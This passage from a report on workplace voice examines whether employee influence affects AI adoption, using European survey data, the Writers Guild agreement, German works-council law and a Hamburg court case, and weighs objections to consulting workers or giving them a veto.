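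The voice gap is also an awkward measure of progress because it can widen when workers' expectations rise. In the study's data, part of the gap among unionised workers exists because they want more input. If a company started consulting its staff, their voice gap could in principle grow if they discovered how many decisions had been made without them.

### Influence and AI use in Europe

Employees with more influence at work tend to use AI more, at least in the jobs where AI can do the most. *From Exposure to Adoption* uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey to study about 28,000 employees in 35 countries. It measures influence by how often employees are consulted before objectives are set, help improve work processes, influence decisions important to their work, and apply their own ideas.

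The analysis compares people in the same occupation. If influence helps workers to take up AI, it should matter more to translators, who have many uses for a chatbot, than to kitchen assistants, who have few. The study estimates this extra effect as:

extra chance of using AI = 1.6 percentage points × exposure × influence

Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. Exposure and influence are both measured in standard deviations above the average. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the extra chance of using AI is 1.6 percentage points. With the same influence in an occupation two standard deviations above average in exposure, it is 3.2 points. These differences are modest but not trivial, since only about 12% of workers used AI at all. The 1.6-point estimate allows for education, the content of the job and several other factors that could help workers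 use AI. Without allowing for the separate effects of these factors, the estimate is 2.5 points.

Control over one's own tasks seemed to matter less. Being able to choose the order, method and speed of work had no clear extra effect once the analysis included influence over wider decisions. A translator who can arrange her own day may still be unable to get a licence for a tool or change what her department does with its output.

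The pattern held within countries but was not clear between them. Countries where employees had more influence were not clearly better at turning exposure to AI into use of it, while countries with more workplace training were. The analysis covered only 35 countries, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

The interviews mostly took place in the first half of 2024, so many of the non-users have probably started using AI since then. The survey also measured employees' influence at work in general rather than over the choice of tools, and it measured whether they used AI, not whether they liked it. Employers may consult their most capable staff more often, and those people might have started using AI anyway. Still, the results suggest that giving employees a say doesn't usually make them avoid AI.

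### Agreements and works councils

Unions and works councils can give workers a right to influence which tools are adopted. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won such a right in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they're given was produced by AI. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio consents.

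The agreement lets each writer refuse to use AI in her own writing, but it doesn't let her veto the studio's other uses of AI. It ended a strike of almost five months, which few office workers could sustain. Because it covered all the writers at once, there is no comparison group to show whether the right to refuse made them more or less willing to use AI.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. An employer that plans to use AI must inform the council and discuss the plans with it. If the technology can monitor staff, the employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

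In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to use this right to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court's main reason was that the company couldn't see what employees did in those accounts, so it couldn't use them to monitor staff. The council might well have won if the company had provided an assistant that logged each person's queries, like the one at the Chinese medical-device company. The stronger right therefore protects workers better from surveillance than from a tool that is merely bad or makes extra work.

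### Delay, formality and refusal

Consultation takes time, and AI tools change quickly, so a council could spend six months negotiating over a product that the vendor replaces a month later. Many workers also seem to expect participation to be inefficient. In a survey reported in *Having a voice in your group*, 55% of American full-time employees predicted that a group would produce less if it openly discussed its work and set its own goals than if its supervisor lectured it and set the goals.

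Consulting workers doesn't always take extra working time. At the Chinese clothing factory, the discussions replaced existing meetings. Choosing software would take longer, but skipping consultation can also waste time, as when the medical-device company had to halve its quota after three months of complaints from its branches.

Legal rights to representation have a weaker record than direct participation. Doucouliagos combined 43 studies in *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* and found that productivity was positively associated with taking part in decisions but negatively associated with laws requiring codetermination, which gives workers a formal share in running the company. That analysis is old, and more recent research cited in *Having a voice in your group* finds that such laws have little or no effect on companies' performance.

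Giving workers a voice can be a matter of fairness as well as productivity. Desmond and Wilson criticise Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who oversaw the Harwood research until his death in 1947, for defending workplace democracy as efficient rather than as fair. An employer who values voice only for its effect on output has no reason to keep it if output doesn't rise.

Consultation can also be a formality. In 1943 Harwood set up a committee of managers and workers, on condition that it didn't discuss wages or hours. When the workers' representatives asked for a minute of silent prayer each day for people in the armed forces, management objected to the lost time and eventually allowed five minutes once a week. The committee later discussed wages, overtime and holidays, so a weak committee can gain influence, but the workers voted for a union three years later.

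A company that asks for opinions after signing the contract risks losing whatever trust its staff had in their leaders. Employees can judge whether a consultation is genuine by asking what it could still change. If it could change only the training dates, the company is just informing them. Many shop and warehouse workers may be unable to expect more than this, since their scheduling software is often chosen before it reaches them.

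The most serious objection to a veto is that workers may refuse a tool that would help them. Sales staff at the Chinese online education company rarely used the AI tool for promising customers until they were required to, and afterwards many chose to keep using it. If they had voted on it beforehand, they might have rejected it. Workers also have conflicting interests. At the law firm where AI freed paralegals for more interesting work, the junior attorneys might have voted against the change and the paralegals for it.

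Refusing a useful tool can be reasonable, though. An insurance adjuster may accept that software handles simple claims well and still oppose it because her colleagues will lose their jobs because of it. A guarantee against layoffs might change her mind, but more evidence of the software's accuracy wouldn't.

If staff doubt that the tool works, they and their managers could agree to a short trial, with a staff vote at the end. Staff would then judge the tool by their own results rather than by a sales pitch or a rumour. Managers would have to be willing to accept a vote against the tool, and to run the trial before signing a long contract.
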